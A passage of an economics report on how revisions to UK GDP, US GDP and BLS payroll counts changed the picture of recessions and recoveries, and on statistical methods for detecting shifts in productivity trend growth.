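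Larger revisions followed. By 2018 the ONS estimated that the economy had grown 0.6 percent in the first quarter of 2012, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility (2018), the government's independent budget forecaster. The estimate for 2012 as a whole had risen from about zero to 1.4 percent. At an annual rate, the first-quarter figure had changed by about 3 points, more than the American figure changed in February 2009. The 2018 data showed moderate growth instead of a recession, a difference too large to be explained by rounding.

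The early figures affected official forecasts. In December 2012, the Office for Budget Responsibility had data showing that GDP had fallen in three quarters. The data suggested that its November 2011 forecast had been too optimistic, and the Office became more pessimistic about the years ahead. Later revisions reversed that judgment of the 2011 forecast.

More than a year after a supposed peak, GDP data can still show a recession that later revisions remove. In *UK Recessions and Expansions Phases and GDP data revisions*, Ana Galvão, an economist at the University of Warwick, applies a standard rule for dating recessions to versions of the data published at different times. The version from the last quarter of 2012 shows a peak in the third quarter of 2011, followed by a recession. The 2019 version shows neither. Galvão recommends checking GDP against other indicators. In this case, construction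 indicators and retail orders suggested an expansion, while consumer confidence suggested a recession.

### Britain's recovery from the pandemic

On September 1, 2023, the ONS announced that GDP had been 0.6 percent above its pre-pandemic level in the last quarter of 2021. It had previously estimated GDP at 1.2 percent below that level. The difference was about £39 billion of output a year, and the correction came 20 months after the quarter ended.

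The Office for National Statistics (2023) attributed the revision mainly to better data on what businesses spend on materials and services from other firms. GDP counts only the value a business adds, which is its output minus these costs. The ONS receives sales figures quickly but needs 18 to 24 months to assemble and reconcile full data on costs. Until then, it assumes that each industry's costs remain a constant share of its sales.

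A business with sales of £100 and costs of £60 adds £40 of value. If its sales rise to £105 and costs stay at 60 percent of sales, value added grows by 5 percent, to £42. But if costs rise only to £61, value added grows by 10 percent, to £44. An error in the assumed costs has a large effect because value added is the difference between two larger numbers, much as productivity growth is the difference between output growth and hours growth.

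The pandemic changed how businesses operated, so an assumption based on 2020 worked badly for 2021. The ONS raised its estimate of services growth in 2021 from 7.0 to 10.9 percent. In retail, replacing an estimate based on sales with a more detailed one based on shops' margins raised estimated growth from 1.5 to 10.8 percent. Inventories were again hard to measure, and the ONS revised its estimate for 2020 from a fall of £11.4 billion to a rise of £2.5 billion.

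| Quarterly GDP growth (percent) | Earlier estimate | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st quarter 2020 | −2.6 | −2.7 |
| 2nd quarter 2020 | −21.0 | −20.3 |
| 3rd quarter 2020 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| 4th quarter 2020 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1st quarter 2021 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| 2nd quarter 2021 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 3rd quarter 2021 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 4th quarter 2021 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The early data had the direction of GDP right in every quarter, so they showed when the collapse began and when the recovery started. But small errors in growth added up to a large error in the level of GDP, most of which came from the collapse in the second quarter of 2020 and the reopening a year later.

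The error lasted long enough to affect how people saw the British economy. As late as August 2023, the ONS estimated that GDP in the second quarter of that year was 0.2 percent below its pre-pandemic level, which put Britain last among the major advanced economies. At the end of September, it revised the estimate to 1.8 percent above that level, according to GDN Online (2023).

Critics accused the ONS of a blunder. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics regulator, reviewed the case in *Revisions of estimates of UK Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* (2023) and called the harshest criticism misplaced. It observed that people had reacted less to the size of the revision than to its conflict with their beliefs about the economy. Britain was the first country to put its 2021 data through this full reconciliation. The regulator found that Canada, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands later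 made revisions of similar size, so the earlier ranking had compared figures that statisticians had not finished correcting.

### Are the errors larger at turning points?

BEA's reliability studies report averages over many years, such as the 1.21 points between the first and latest estimates of real GDP growth. For the fourth quarter of 2008, the difference is now 4.7 points, almost four times as much. An average can hide such cases because turning points are rare. If the average revision is 1 point in 90 ordinary quarters and 3 points in 10 quarters around recessions, the overall average is

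(90 × 1 + 10 × 3) ÷ 100 = 1.2 points

Tests of direction have a similar weakness. The 97 percent record for nominal GDP comes from a lenient test, and a test on real GDP would be only somewhat stricter. In the December 2025 data, real GDP grew in 83 of the 96 quarters from 1999 to 2022, so someone who always predicted growth would have been right 86 percent of the time and would have missed every downturn.

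British GDP revisions since 1961 have tended to be larger around turning points, according to the Office for National Statistics. Its 2023 revision changed quarterly growth by an average of 0.24 percentage points for 2020 and 2021, compared with 0.09 points for the whole period since 1997. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis's July 2011 revision lowered annual growth for 2009 by 0.9 points, three times the average for such revisions.

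The pattern depends on how one measures it, however. The British regulator compared revisions with the size of the growth rates. By that standard, the early estimates were better for the pandemic than for the financial crisis or normal times, because a revision of 0.7 points is small relative to a 20 percent fall in GDP.

The best-known cases are also weak evidence, because people remember them for their large revisions. A fair test would compare every quarter near a turning point with every other quarter. The ONS averages by decade are too coarse for this. They show three-year revisions of 0.3 points for the 2000s, which included the financial crisis, and 0.2 points for both the 1990s and the period from 2010 to 2020, which included the start of the pandemic. One of the largest British revisions was for early 2012, where later data show no turning point. The evidence suggests that revisions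 are larger in percentage points during deep recessions and sharp recoveries, but it does not establish this for mild ones.

At mild turning points, growth is often close to zero, so a revision of ordinary size can change its sign. If BEA first reports growth of 0.5 percent, an average-sized downward revision of 1.2 points turns it into a fall of 0.7 percent. This is how GDP estimates could have the wrong sign both before and after the December 2007 peak.

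The errors also go in both directions. The first figure for late 2008 was too high, while the British figures for 2012 and 2021 were too low. Since 1961, upward and downward revisions made to British growth figures in the first three months after publication have roughly canceled out, so an analyst can't correct a first estimate by assuming it is too high or too low.

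## US job counts revised down, 2024 to 2026

The monthly count of US jobs is usually more reliable than GDP. Since 2004, annual revisions have changed the level of private employment by an average of 0.3 percent and the level of GDP by 0.7 percent, according to *Measuring Payroll Employment* (Decker, 2026). But in February 2025 and again in February 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that it had overcounted jobs by more than half a million. The 2026 correction cut estimated job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, or about 15,000 a month in an economy with 158 million jobs. President Trump dismissed the head of the agency between the two corrections.

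### How BLS counts jobs

Every month BLS asks about 120,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they had on their payrolls in the pay period that included the 12th. These employers account for about a quarter of all payroll jobs. BLS calculates how fast employment grew at the workplaces that answered in both the current and the previous month, and applies that rate to its previous estimate:

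jobs this month = jobs last month × (1 + growth rate at workplaces that answered both times) + forecast for new and closed businesses

BLS estimates employment industry by industry and then removes normal seasonal swings. Because each estimate builds on the one before, small errors add up. If estimated growth is too high by 0.04 percentage points every month, the count is almost 0.5 percent too high after a year.

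BLS needs the forecast because its survey can't measure openings and closings as they happen. A new business cannot enter the survey until at least a year after it hires its first worker. BLS also can't readily tell which businesses have closed, because many open ones don't answer the survey either. It first assumes that employment at workplaces that stopped answering grew at the same rate as at the others. In effect, this assumes that new businesses add about as many jobs as closed ones lose. New businesses usually add more, so BLS estimates the difference with its net birth-death model, which extrapolates from about five years of past data. Decker, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, calculates that the model's forecasts made up more than 70 percent of the private-sector job growth BLS originally published for the year to March 2025.

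BLS revises each month's figure twice over the next two months, as late survey responses arrive and it recalculates the seasonal adjustment. Once a year it also makes a benchmark revision, replacing its March estimate with a count based mainly on employers' unemployment insurance filings, which cover about 97 percent of jobs. It publishes a preliminary figure in August or September and the final one the following February.

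The benchmark corrects the number of jobs but gives little information about when the error arose. BLS assumes that the error built up evenly over the 12 months to March, so a correction of −900,000 lowers job growth by about 75,000 a month. A BLS researcher quoted by Decker called this assumption "almost certainly wrong." For the months after March, BLS starts from the corrected level, keeps the survey's growth rates and adds new forecasts from the model. The benchmark can therefore show that hiring was weak over a year, but not in which month it weakened, which the NBER committee needs to know to date a recession.

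Revising the counts also takes a long time. BLS did not settle its job counts for the months from April 2024 to March 2025 until February 2026, 11 to 22 months later.

### The corrections for 2024, 2025 and 2026

| Jobs in March of | Preliminary correction (thousands) | Final correction (thousands) | Final correction (percent of jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +43 | −16 | less than 0.05 |
| 2019 | −501 | −505 | −0.3 |
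| 2020 | −173 | −121 | −0.1 |
| 2021 | −166 | −7 | less than 0.05 |
| 2022 | +462 | +506 | +0.3 |
| 2023 | −306 | −187 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | −818 | −598 | −0.4 |
| 2025 | −911 | −862 | −0.5 |
| 2026 | −79 | due February 2027 | |

The job figures come from Reuters (2026) and are not seasonally adjusted. With seasonal adjustment, the correction for March 2025 was −898,000.

From 2014 to 2023, no correction exceeded 0.3 percent of jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025). The 2025 correction was the largest since 2009, when BLS cut its count by 902,000 jobs, or 0.7 percent.

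A correction of half a percent of all jobs is large relative to annual growth, because employment seldom grows by much more than 1 or 2 percent a year. The 2025 correction cut BLS's estimate of job growth in the year to March 2025 roughly in half, from about 1.76 million to about 860,000.

The monthly figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) revise average job growth for January to April 2025 from 123,000 a month to 42,000, and for May to December from 12,000 a month to less than 2,000. The earlier estimates already showed that job growth had nearly stopped after April. The benchmark revision confirmed this and showed that growth had also been weak earlier in the year.

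The first monthly estimates understated this weakness. On July 3, 2025, BLS reported that the economy had added 147,000 jobs in June. By September 5 it had revised this to a loss of 13,000, according to nteract's *The Jobs Report Has a Second Draft*, and the benchmark made it a loss of 20,000. Sampling error also makes single months hard to interpret. BLS considers a monthly change statistically significant only if it reaches about 122,000 jobs. In the corrected data for 2025, only October's loss of 140,000 was that large.

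The final correction surprised few people. The unemployment insurance records come out every quarter, so analysts can estimate the benchmark in advance. Mutikani (2026) reported that economists had expected a downward revision of 750,000 to 900,000 jobs. Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller, who wanted lower interest rates, had already taken the expected revision into account. "This does not remotely look like a healthy labor market," he said in a statement quoted in OPB's *U.S. unexpectedly adds 130,000 jobs in January after a weak 2025* (2026).

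Weak job growth did not by itself mean a recession. Unemployment rose only from 4.0 to 4.4 percent between January and December 2025. Reuters attributed the slowdown in hiring partly to employers' uncertainty about the economy and about whether AI would let them replace workers, and partly to retirements and immigration enforcement, which had reduced the number of available workers. When the labor force hardly grows, the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. The payroll count doesn't measure how much of the slowdown came from employers and how much from the supply of workers.

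The preliminary correction for March 2026 was much smaller, lowering average job growth over the previous year from 18,000 to 11,000 a month before seasonal adjustment. But the total combines larger errors that partly offset each other. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) lowered the count by 154,600 jobs in retail and raised it by 135,100 in transportation and warehousing. It lowered the count for the private sector as a whole by 178,000 jobs and raised the count for government by 99,000.

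The day before BLS published this figure, Berger (2026) wrote in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* that a small increase was most likely, because the insurance records then available, for April to December 2025, showed more job growth than the survey did. He added that a further cut was less likely because BLS had already lowered its figures for those months in February. He was wrong about the direction but right that a third large cut was unlikely.

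The preliminary cut of 79,000 jobs may still shrink or disappear. In six of the eight years from 2018 to 2025, the final figure was higher than the preliminary one, and the average change over all eight was about +73,000. Goldman Sachs also expected a smaller final cut, according to Econbrowser's *So Much for the Manufacturing Employment Renaissance* (2026).

### Why BLS counted too many jobs

The birth-death model is a plausible cause of the revisions because it relies on old data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) explains in its *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions* that the insurance records used in the model arrive six to nine months late and that a sharp change in trend can cause large errors. This happened in the recession of 2008 and 2009. The model had been adding 800,000 to 1 million jobs a year, and BLS later found that the true figure had dropped below 300,000.

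The model also caused part of the 2024 correction. It forecast 1,365,000 jobs for the year to March 2024, which was 256,000 more than the actual figure of 1,109,000. That difference was about 40 percent of the correction to private employment. For 2025, Decker puts the model's share at 14 percent, compared with an average of 82 percent in the large corrections of 2009, 2010 and 2012.

One reason for the improvement is that BLS had begun to correct the model. In February 2025 it recalculated the forecasts for April to October 2024 using current survey data, which made the 2025 correction about 200,000 jobs smaller than it would have been. Since February 2026, BLS has used current survey data in the model every month. This should help the model respond to a turning point, but Decker warns that it may also exaggerate random changes in the survey.

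Most of the 2025 error must have come from elsewhere. In September 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) named two likely sources, based on preliminary research. Some businesses had reported more jobs to the survey than to the insurance system, and businesses that did not answer the survey had reported fewer jobs to the insurance system than those that did. BLS did not estimate how much each contributed.

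Falling response rates may have contributed to the second problem. Decker shows that fewer of the businesses BLS selects now agree to take part and keep responding. Fewer responses make an estimate less precise, but they bias it only if the businesses that don't respond differ from those that do, as BLS's research suggests they did. Low response rates can't explain why businesses that did respond reported different numbers to the survey than to the insurance system.

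Immigration might explain that difference. *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker, 2026) suggests that employers counted workers without legal status in the survey but left them out of their insurance filings. This would fit the timing of the corrections, which were large after a period of high immigration and small after immigration fell. Baker also notes that in 2025 BLS lowered its employment estimates by 0.6 percent overall, but by 0.9 percent in hotels and restaurants and 0.9 percent in nondurable manufacturing, which includes food processing. He adds that a serious test would need more detailed industry data.

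Other industry figures fit the immigration explanation less well. In the 2024 correction, BLS raised its job count for nondurable manufacturing by 0.7 percent. It cut the count for construction, which employs many immigrants, by 0.4 percent, the same as the average. Among the major sectors, information, which includes publishing, software and broadcasting, had the largest percentage cut, at 2.1 percent. The preliminary figures for 2025 show a below-average cut in construction and, again, the largest cut in information. Immigration may have played a part, but these figures make it doubtful that it was the main cause.

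If Baker is right, some of the jobs BLS removed were real, and the survey was closer to the truth than the insurance records. Berger similarly says that nobody knows which of the two sets of answers is correct. BLS describes the benchmark revision as the difference between two counts that each contain errors.

### Could BLS correct the count sooner?

The insurance records come out every quarter, so BLS could in principle benchmark its figures four times a year. It estimated in 2015 that this would cost $7.5 million annually. Two researchers proposed a method in 2017 that generally improved accuracy, and another researcher endorsed it in 2021. That same year BLS stopped work on quarterly benchmarking, saying that every method it had tried produced "numerous critical issues." One difficulty is that the survey and the insurance records have different seasonal patterns. The records are also revised,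 so an earlier benchmark would use less reliable data.

As a compromise, Decker suggests that BLS use the quarterly records to adjust its estimates without fully replacing them. He also discusses data from tax withholding and from private payroll companies. Australia published weekly job figures based on tax withholding data from 2020 to 2025, and researchers at the Federal Reserve have found that payroll company data help predict the benchmark revisions.

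### The dismissal of the commissioner

In August 2025, Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after a jobs report that lowered the figures for earlier months. American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026) recounts that he called the data "rigged" without providing evidence of manipulation. He pointed to the monthly revisions and to the preliminary 2024 revision, which lowered the job count by 818,000. A month later, his administration called BLS "broken" after the agency published a preliminary revision that lowered the count by 911,000.

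Monthly revisions had become larger. Decker found that the average change between the first and third estimates was 0.059 percent of private employment in 2025, or about 80,000 jobs, compared with 0.028 percent from 2015 to 2019. Most of the 2025 revisions came from changes in the underlying data, for example when businesses answered late, and less than a tenth came from seasonal adjustment.

BLS makes these revisions on a published schedule, whether the news is good or bad. The annual benchmark is also routine. Economic Policy Institute's *Today's BLS preliminary benchmark revisions are necessary for timely and accurate data* (2025) defended it by pointing out that the insurance records are more accurate than the survey but arrive later. BLS also makes mistakes, such as counting about 16,000 railroad jobs twice, which it corrected with the 2019 benchmark. But a large revision is not evidence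 of such a mistake, because even a well-run survey has to estimate what late or missing businesses would have reported.

The record also gives little support to the charge of manipulation. While Joe Biden was president, BLS announced preliminary revisions that raised the job count by 462,000 in 2022 but lowered it by 306,000 in 2023 and 818,000 in 2024. An agency trying to help Biden would have had no reason to publish the downward revisions. Outside analysts can check the benchmarks against the insurance records, which employers file with the states.

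A better-founded criticism is that BLS was slow to fix a known problem. It acknowledged in 2025 that the birth-death model had made persistent and relatively large errors since the 2020 benchmark, but did not change the monthly method until 2026.

### The missing month

Because of the federal government shutdown in the fall of 2025, BLS did not collect the household survey for October. That month has no official unemployment rate, and a benchmark revision cannot supply one. Unemployment had been rising, and the gap also affected the three-month averages that the Sahm rule uses. BLS did publish a payroll figure for October, but the shutdown disrupted the collection and timing of payroll data through the end of the year. Another shutdown then delayed the final 2025 benchmark from February 6 to February 11, 2026 (RSM, *The upcoming benchmark revisions to jobs data*, 2026).

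While BLS was correcting the payroll count, the main alternative was the household survey, which produces the unemployment rate. The benchmark doesn't change that rate, but Decker cautions against concluding that this makes it more trustworthy. BLS has no complete count of unemployed people to compare with the survey, so errors in the rate can remain uncorrected, much as Griliches said of the figures for services.

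## What the cases have in common and how long detection takes

Economists took four to nine years to accept each of the three shifts in US productivity growth since 1970. The NBER committee took about a year to announce the recession that followed the peak of December 2007. The table compares these delays with two cases in which the main problem was inaccurate early data.

| Change | Began | Data first showed it | Widely accepted | Main cause of delay |
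|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity slowdown of the 1970s | About 1973 | Early 1975 | 1979 | Recognition lag |
| Productivity revival of the 1990s | About 1995–96 | Late 1997 to mid-1998 | Early 2000 | Revision lag, then recognition lag |
| Productivity slowdown of the mid-2000s | About 2004 | August 2007 | By about 2013 | Recognition lag, made worse by revisions |
| Recession of 2008–09 | January 2008 | During 2008, in payrolls | December 2008 | Recognition lag |
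| Depth of the fall in GDP in late 2008 | 4th quarter 2008 | February 2009 | July 2011 | Revision lag |
| Weak job growth in the year to March 2025 | Spring 2024 | September 2025 | February 2026 | Revision lag |

Some of these dates are matters of judgment. For example, 1979 is when the Council of Economic Advisers cut its estimate of trend growth to 1.5 percent, and August 2007 is when a statistical model first clearly detected the slowdown of the mid-2000s, as Kahn and Rich (2011) report in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed*.

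Revision lag mattered most when people knew roughly what was happening but not how large it was, and it ended when fuller records arrived. Recognition lag mattered most when people were unsure whether a change would last. Publication lag was short in every case. Definition lag was never the main source of delay, because changes such as counting software as investment raised measured growth both before and after the turning point.

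The recognition lag depends mainly on how large a change is relative to the noise around it, which is why the 2020 recession took so little time to announce. Simple formulas can quantify this relationship.

### How forecasters update a trend

Edge and colleagues assume that productivity growth in any year is the sum of a trend and random noise, and that the trend itself changes a little every year. Analysts see only the sum. If they know how much the trend and the noise usually vary, their best estimate of the trend comes from the rule mentioned earlier, the Kalman filter:

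new trend estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

The number λ (lambda) is the share of each surprise that the analyst treats as lasting. Suppose the old estimate is 1.5 percent, λ is 0.115 and productivity grows by 3 percent. The surprise is 1.5 points, so the estimate rises by 0.17 points, to 1.67 percent. If productivity grows by 3 percent again, the surprise is smaller and the estimate rises by only 0.15 points. After n years at the new rate, the estimate has absorbed this share of the shift:

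share absorbed = 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

| λ (per year) | Years to absorb half of a lasting shift | Years to absorb 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.078 | 8.5 | 28 |
| 0.115 | 5.7 | 19 |
| 0.22 | 2.8 | 9.3 |

A high λ makes the estimate respond faster, but to noise as well as to real shifts. The best value depends on q, the variance of the yearly changes in the trend divided by the variance of the noise:

λ = (q ÷ 2) × (√(1 + 4 ÷ q) − 1)

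A λ of 0.115 is right if the trend typically moves about an eighth as much in a year as the noise does, and 0.22 is right if it moves about a quarter as much.

The true ratio is uncertain. Edge and colleagues took their main value from a study of GDP growth and the higher one from another study, and they warn that the margins of error are very wide. In one study the range included zero. A ratio of zero would mean that the trend never changes, so analysts should ignore every surprise. These estimates also come from revised data. First-published figures contain additional errors, so the best response to them is probably even slower.

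The table compares the rule's estimates with the average long-run forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

| Early in | Survey forecast (percent a year) | Rule, λ = 0.115, data of the time | Rule, λ = 0.22, data of the time | Rule, λ = 0.115, data as of 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1997 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 1999 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
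| 2001 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 2004 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

With λ at 0.115 and the data of the time, the rule reproduced the survey's dips in 1997 and 2002 and its later rises. With λ at 0.22, the estimates moved too much. A λ of about 0.10 best fit the changes in the survey, which means forecasters absorbed half of a surprise in about six and a half years. Ten yearly forecasts are a small sample, and a good match does not prove that forecasters reasoned this way.

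The last column separates recognition lag from revision lag. With the better data of 2004, the rule would have given a higher estimate in 1997, mainly because the revisions had raised growth in earlier years. But the estimate would have risen by only 0.2 points between 1995 and 2000, while actual growth rose by more than a point, so more accurate data would not have made the rule detect the revival quickly.

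The rule's main weakness is its assumption that the trend changes a little every year. French, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, argues in *Estimating changes in trend growth of total factor productivity* (2001) that the TFP trend changes rarely but by a lot, as in 1973. If so, a fixed λ is too high in ordinary years, which lets noise into the estimate, and too low just after the trend changes.

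### How many years a shift takes to detect

The updating rule gives a best guess but does not show when an analyst can be confident that the trend has changed. A simple significance test gives a rough answer. The illustrative calculation below does not come from any of these studies.

Suppose an analyst knows the old average growth rate and when the possible shift began. Each year's growth differs from the trend by independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. The average over n years then has a standard deviation of σ ÷ √n. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, the analyst announces a shift only if this average exceeds the old one by 1.64 × σ ÷ √n. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift, the shift must be larger than this threshold by another 0.84 × σ ÷ √n. Adding the two numbers and solving for n gives

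years needed ≈ 6.2 × (noise ÷ shift)²

| Lasting shift in growth (percentage points a year) | Years needed if the noise is 1 point | Years needed if the noise is 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 56 |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Because the ratio is squared, a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect. Edge and colleagues report that the standard deviation of yearly productivity growth was about as large as the shifts of the 1970s and 1990s. For shifts of that size, the formula gives a detection time of about six years. The Council took about that long to recognize the slowdown, and forecasters took a little less time to accept the revival.

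Using quarterly figures does not make detection faster. If the noise is independent from quarter to quarter, annualized quarterly growth is twice as noisy as yearly growth. The test therefore needs four times as many observations, which take the same number of years to collect.

Less noise in the data would make detection faster. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, found that the standard deviation of quarterly productivity growth fell from 4.2 percentage points in 1948–73 to 2.5 after 1995. If that decline was entirely due to less noise, the time needed to detect a shift of a given size fell by more than 60 percent.

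In other ways, the formula is too optimistic. Real analysts do not know when a shift began, and they work with data that statisticians will revise. Recoveries also produce several strong years in a row, so the noise is not independent from one year to the next. Tests that search for an unknown break date need stronger evidence, and they usually cannot find a break near the end of the data.

French, for example, looked for breaks in TFP growth with data from 1959 to 1998 and found a significant one only in 1973. But the standard method he used doesn't look for breaks in the first and last 15 percent of the sample, so the latest break it could have found was in mid-1993. Although the data covered about three years of the productivity revival, the test could not have dated a break to 1995, however strong the recent figures were.

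Standard tests were also slow to detect the slowdown in GDP growth after 2000. Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella (2017), in *Tracking the slowdown in long-run GDP growth*, repeated two such tests with each new data release. One put the break in the second quarter of 2000, but neither showed a significant change until about mid-2012, even with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. At the 5 percent level, the test that dated the break did not reach significance until the summer of 2014, according to the economists' VoxEU summary of an earlier version of the paper.

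### Better data or more years?

In *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (2025), Goto, Jacobs and van Norden estimated how much of the uncertainty about the trend comes from bad data and how much from having too few years of data. Their model divides true productivity growth into a trend and a temporary cycle. It treats each published figure as an imperfect measure of true growth, so it also uses revisions as information. They then calculated how much the uncertainty about one year's trend falls as information arrives.

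| Information available | Uncertainty left, labor productivity (percent) | Uncertainty left, TFP (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to the year before | 97 | 92 |
| First figure for the year itself | 81 | 87 |
| All revisions to that figure | 67 | 78 |
| About 12 more years of data | 26 | 36 |

(The first row is slightly below 100 because the calculation treats the model's own settings as known.)

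For labor productivity, the revisions removed 14 percent of the original uncertainty, while the later years removed 41 percent. For TFP, the figures were 9 and 42 percent. Revisions matter, but later growth changes the perceived trend more. The researchers conclude that there are diminishing returns to faster and more precise measurement. Much uncertainty remains even after 12 years. The table measures uncertainty as a variance, so at 26 percent the margin of error is still about half its original width.

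Data quality still affected their results. More than half of the weight in their estimate of the labor productivity trend went to benchmark and later revisions. A similar model that used only the latest data largely missed the decline in trend growth to near zero around 1980. Changing the model's starting assumptions about the size of errors and trend changes also reduced the weight on a year's first labor productivity figure from about 0.15 to 0.06. Economists therefore disagree about how quickly to revise their estimates of the trend, as well as about the trend itself.

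Official estimates of the trend can change long after the event. CBO estimates how fast TFP would have grown in a given year if the economy had been operating at its potential. Goto and colleagues traced its estimates for four years.

| Year | CBO's early estimate of TFP growth at potential (percent) | Estimates published from 2021 onward |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.3 | 2.6 to 2.7 |
| 2000 | 1.3 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
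| 2008 | 1.2 | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| 2010 | 1.2 | About 3.0 |

CBO's estimate of potential TFP growth in 1999 doubled more than twenty years later. New data on TFP do not explain most of these changes. The official figure for actual TFP growth in 2010 stayed near 3 percent throughout, while CBO's estimate of potential TFP growth for that year first fell to 0.6 percent and then jumped to 3 percent in March 2021. CBO had changed its view of how much of the growth in 2010 was a temporary rebound from the recession.

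These four years are extreme cases because all of them are close to recessions. The trend also rises from about −0.5 percent in 2008 to 3 percent in 2010, which seems too fast for a slow-moving underlying rate, so CBO may have changed how it separates trend from cycle. Goto and colleagues' trend estimates usually settle after about five years, and they say their model offers little insight into revisions as late as CBO's.

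### Faster detection with other data

Some economists think they can detect a shift much sooner by using other data along with productivity data. Kahn and Rich, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed a regime-switching model like Chauvet and Piger's recession model, except that its two states are high and low trend growth, at about 2.9 and 1.3 percent a year.

In a simplified example, the noise is 1.5 points a year, an analyst starts with a 10 percent probability of high growth, and productivity then grows by exactly 2.9 percent every year. Each year of such growth is 1.8 times as likely in the high state as in the low one, so it multiplies the odds of high growth by 1.8. The probability rises to 16 percent after one year, 52 percent after four and 91 percent after eight. A second series with the same trend and its own independent noise would halve the time needed to reach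 each probability.

Kahn and Rich added two such series, real hourly pay and consumption per hour worked. In standard growth theory, both rise with productivity in the long run. Consumption does so because households spend more when they expect a lasting rise in income. Output per hour, hourly pay and consumption per hour should therefore share one trend, even if they move differently from quarter to quarter. Kahn and Rich acknowledge, however, that an inaccurate price index could distort several of these series in the same way, so they are not fully independent.

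With only productivity and hours worked, the model still put the probability of high growth at about 50 percent in 2002, six years into the revival. The version that also used pay and consumption put it at 69 percent with data through the end of 1998, and above 90 percent with one more quarter of data. Kahn and Rich concluded that the model would have detected the shift within two years.

That claim depends on when the shift began. Their model dated it to 1997 or early 1998, but most economists put the acceleration around 1995 or 1996. Measured from then, the delay would be about three years. In another version of the paper, Kahn and Rich gave the delay as one quarter. The 2003 version also used revised data and settings estimated from the whole period, including the years after the shift.

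Kahn and Rich ran a more realistic test in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (November 2006), applying the model to the data available each August. The probability of high growth rose clearly in 1998, and by August 1999 it was close to what later data would show. This is better evidence for the method, although they built the model already knowing about the revival. The practical gain was modest, since most forecasters accepted the acceleration within six months of the model's August 1999 result.

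A similar model that uses one productivity series at a time gives a less clear result. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) reports that with data only through 1997, the probability of high growth was rising but far from certain. This test used today's revised data, so the uncertainty at the time was greater. (The same model also gave mixed signals about the recent rise in productivity.)

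Antolin-Diaz and colleagues also claim to detect changes in long-run GDP growth promptly. Their model uses 28 series, including business surveys and jobless claims. Survey answers move with the business cycle but are unlikely to have a long-run trend, so they help show how much of a change in GDP growth is temporary. In the model, GDP and consumption share a long-run growth rate that can change gradually.

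With the data available at the time, the model's estimate of long-run growth fell from the early 2000s onward. By the summer of 2010, the model's results pointed to a significant decline in long-run growth as the reason for the slow recovery, two years earlier than the standard tests but about ten years after the decline began. The earlier version on VoxEU dated this result to the summer of 2011. A forecaster who used the model's best estimate without waiting for statistical significance would have lowered long-run forecasts much sooner.

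### The verdict of November 2006

Kahn and Rich's 2006 article is a stronger test of their method because they made their judgment before anyone knew the outcome. From mid-2005, the model had signaled some risk of a return to slow growth, mainly because real pay was growing slowly. BLS then revised pay growth upward. By November 2006, the model's probability of slow growth was below 5 percent, and Kahn and Rich called the earlier signal a "false alarm" and wrote that trend growth was still close to 3 percent.

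The warning had been right. In August 2007, after revisions had lowered productivity growth for the previous three years, the model assigned a high probability to a slow-growth state that had begun in 2004. About two years into the slowdown, the model's estimated probability of a slowdown had been less than 5 percent.

The model's results then became uncertain again. Early figures showed productivity growing by more than 6 percent in 2009, and by June 2011 the estimated probability of slow growth had dropped to about 40 percent. In August 2011, new figures showed productivity falling for two quarters in a row, and revisions lowered average growth over the previous three years by more than half a point. The probability rose to about 90 percent, so in 2011, seven years after the slowdown began, the model again indicated slow growth, as it had in 2007.

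*Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), a Cleveland Fed article by Kahn, Rich and Alexander Cline, says the model detected both the revival and this slowdown within about two years. That fairly describes its readings from August 2005 to August 2008. But the article shows only one reading a year, which leaves out the mistaken confidence of November 2006, and the readings end before the doubts that followed the recession. Kahn, Rich and Cline do warn that some early signs of a shift have proved illusory, especially around turning points such as the 2007–2009 recession.

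This case also qualifies the finding that later growth matters more than revisions. The model needed several years of evidence, but Kahn and Rich say that revisions were the main trigger for its shift in 2007. A model that uses early figures efficiently can still give the wrong result if those figures are wrong, and its probabilities can make that result look more certain than it is. The 5 percent figure did not fully account for the chance that BEA and BLS would revise down their growth estimates for three years.

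### Speed and false alarms

Any method that reacts faster to real shifts will also react more often to noise. For a shift as large as the noise and an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the simple test gives these waiting times:

| Accepted chance of a false alarm in one test (percent) | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 10 |

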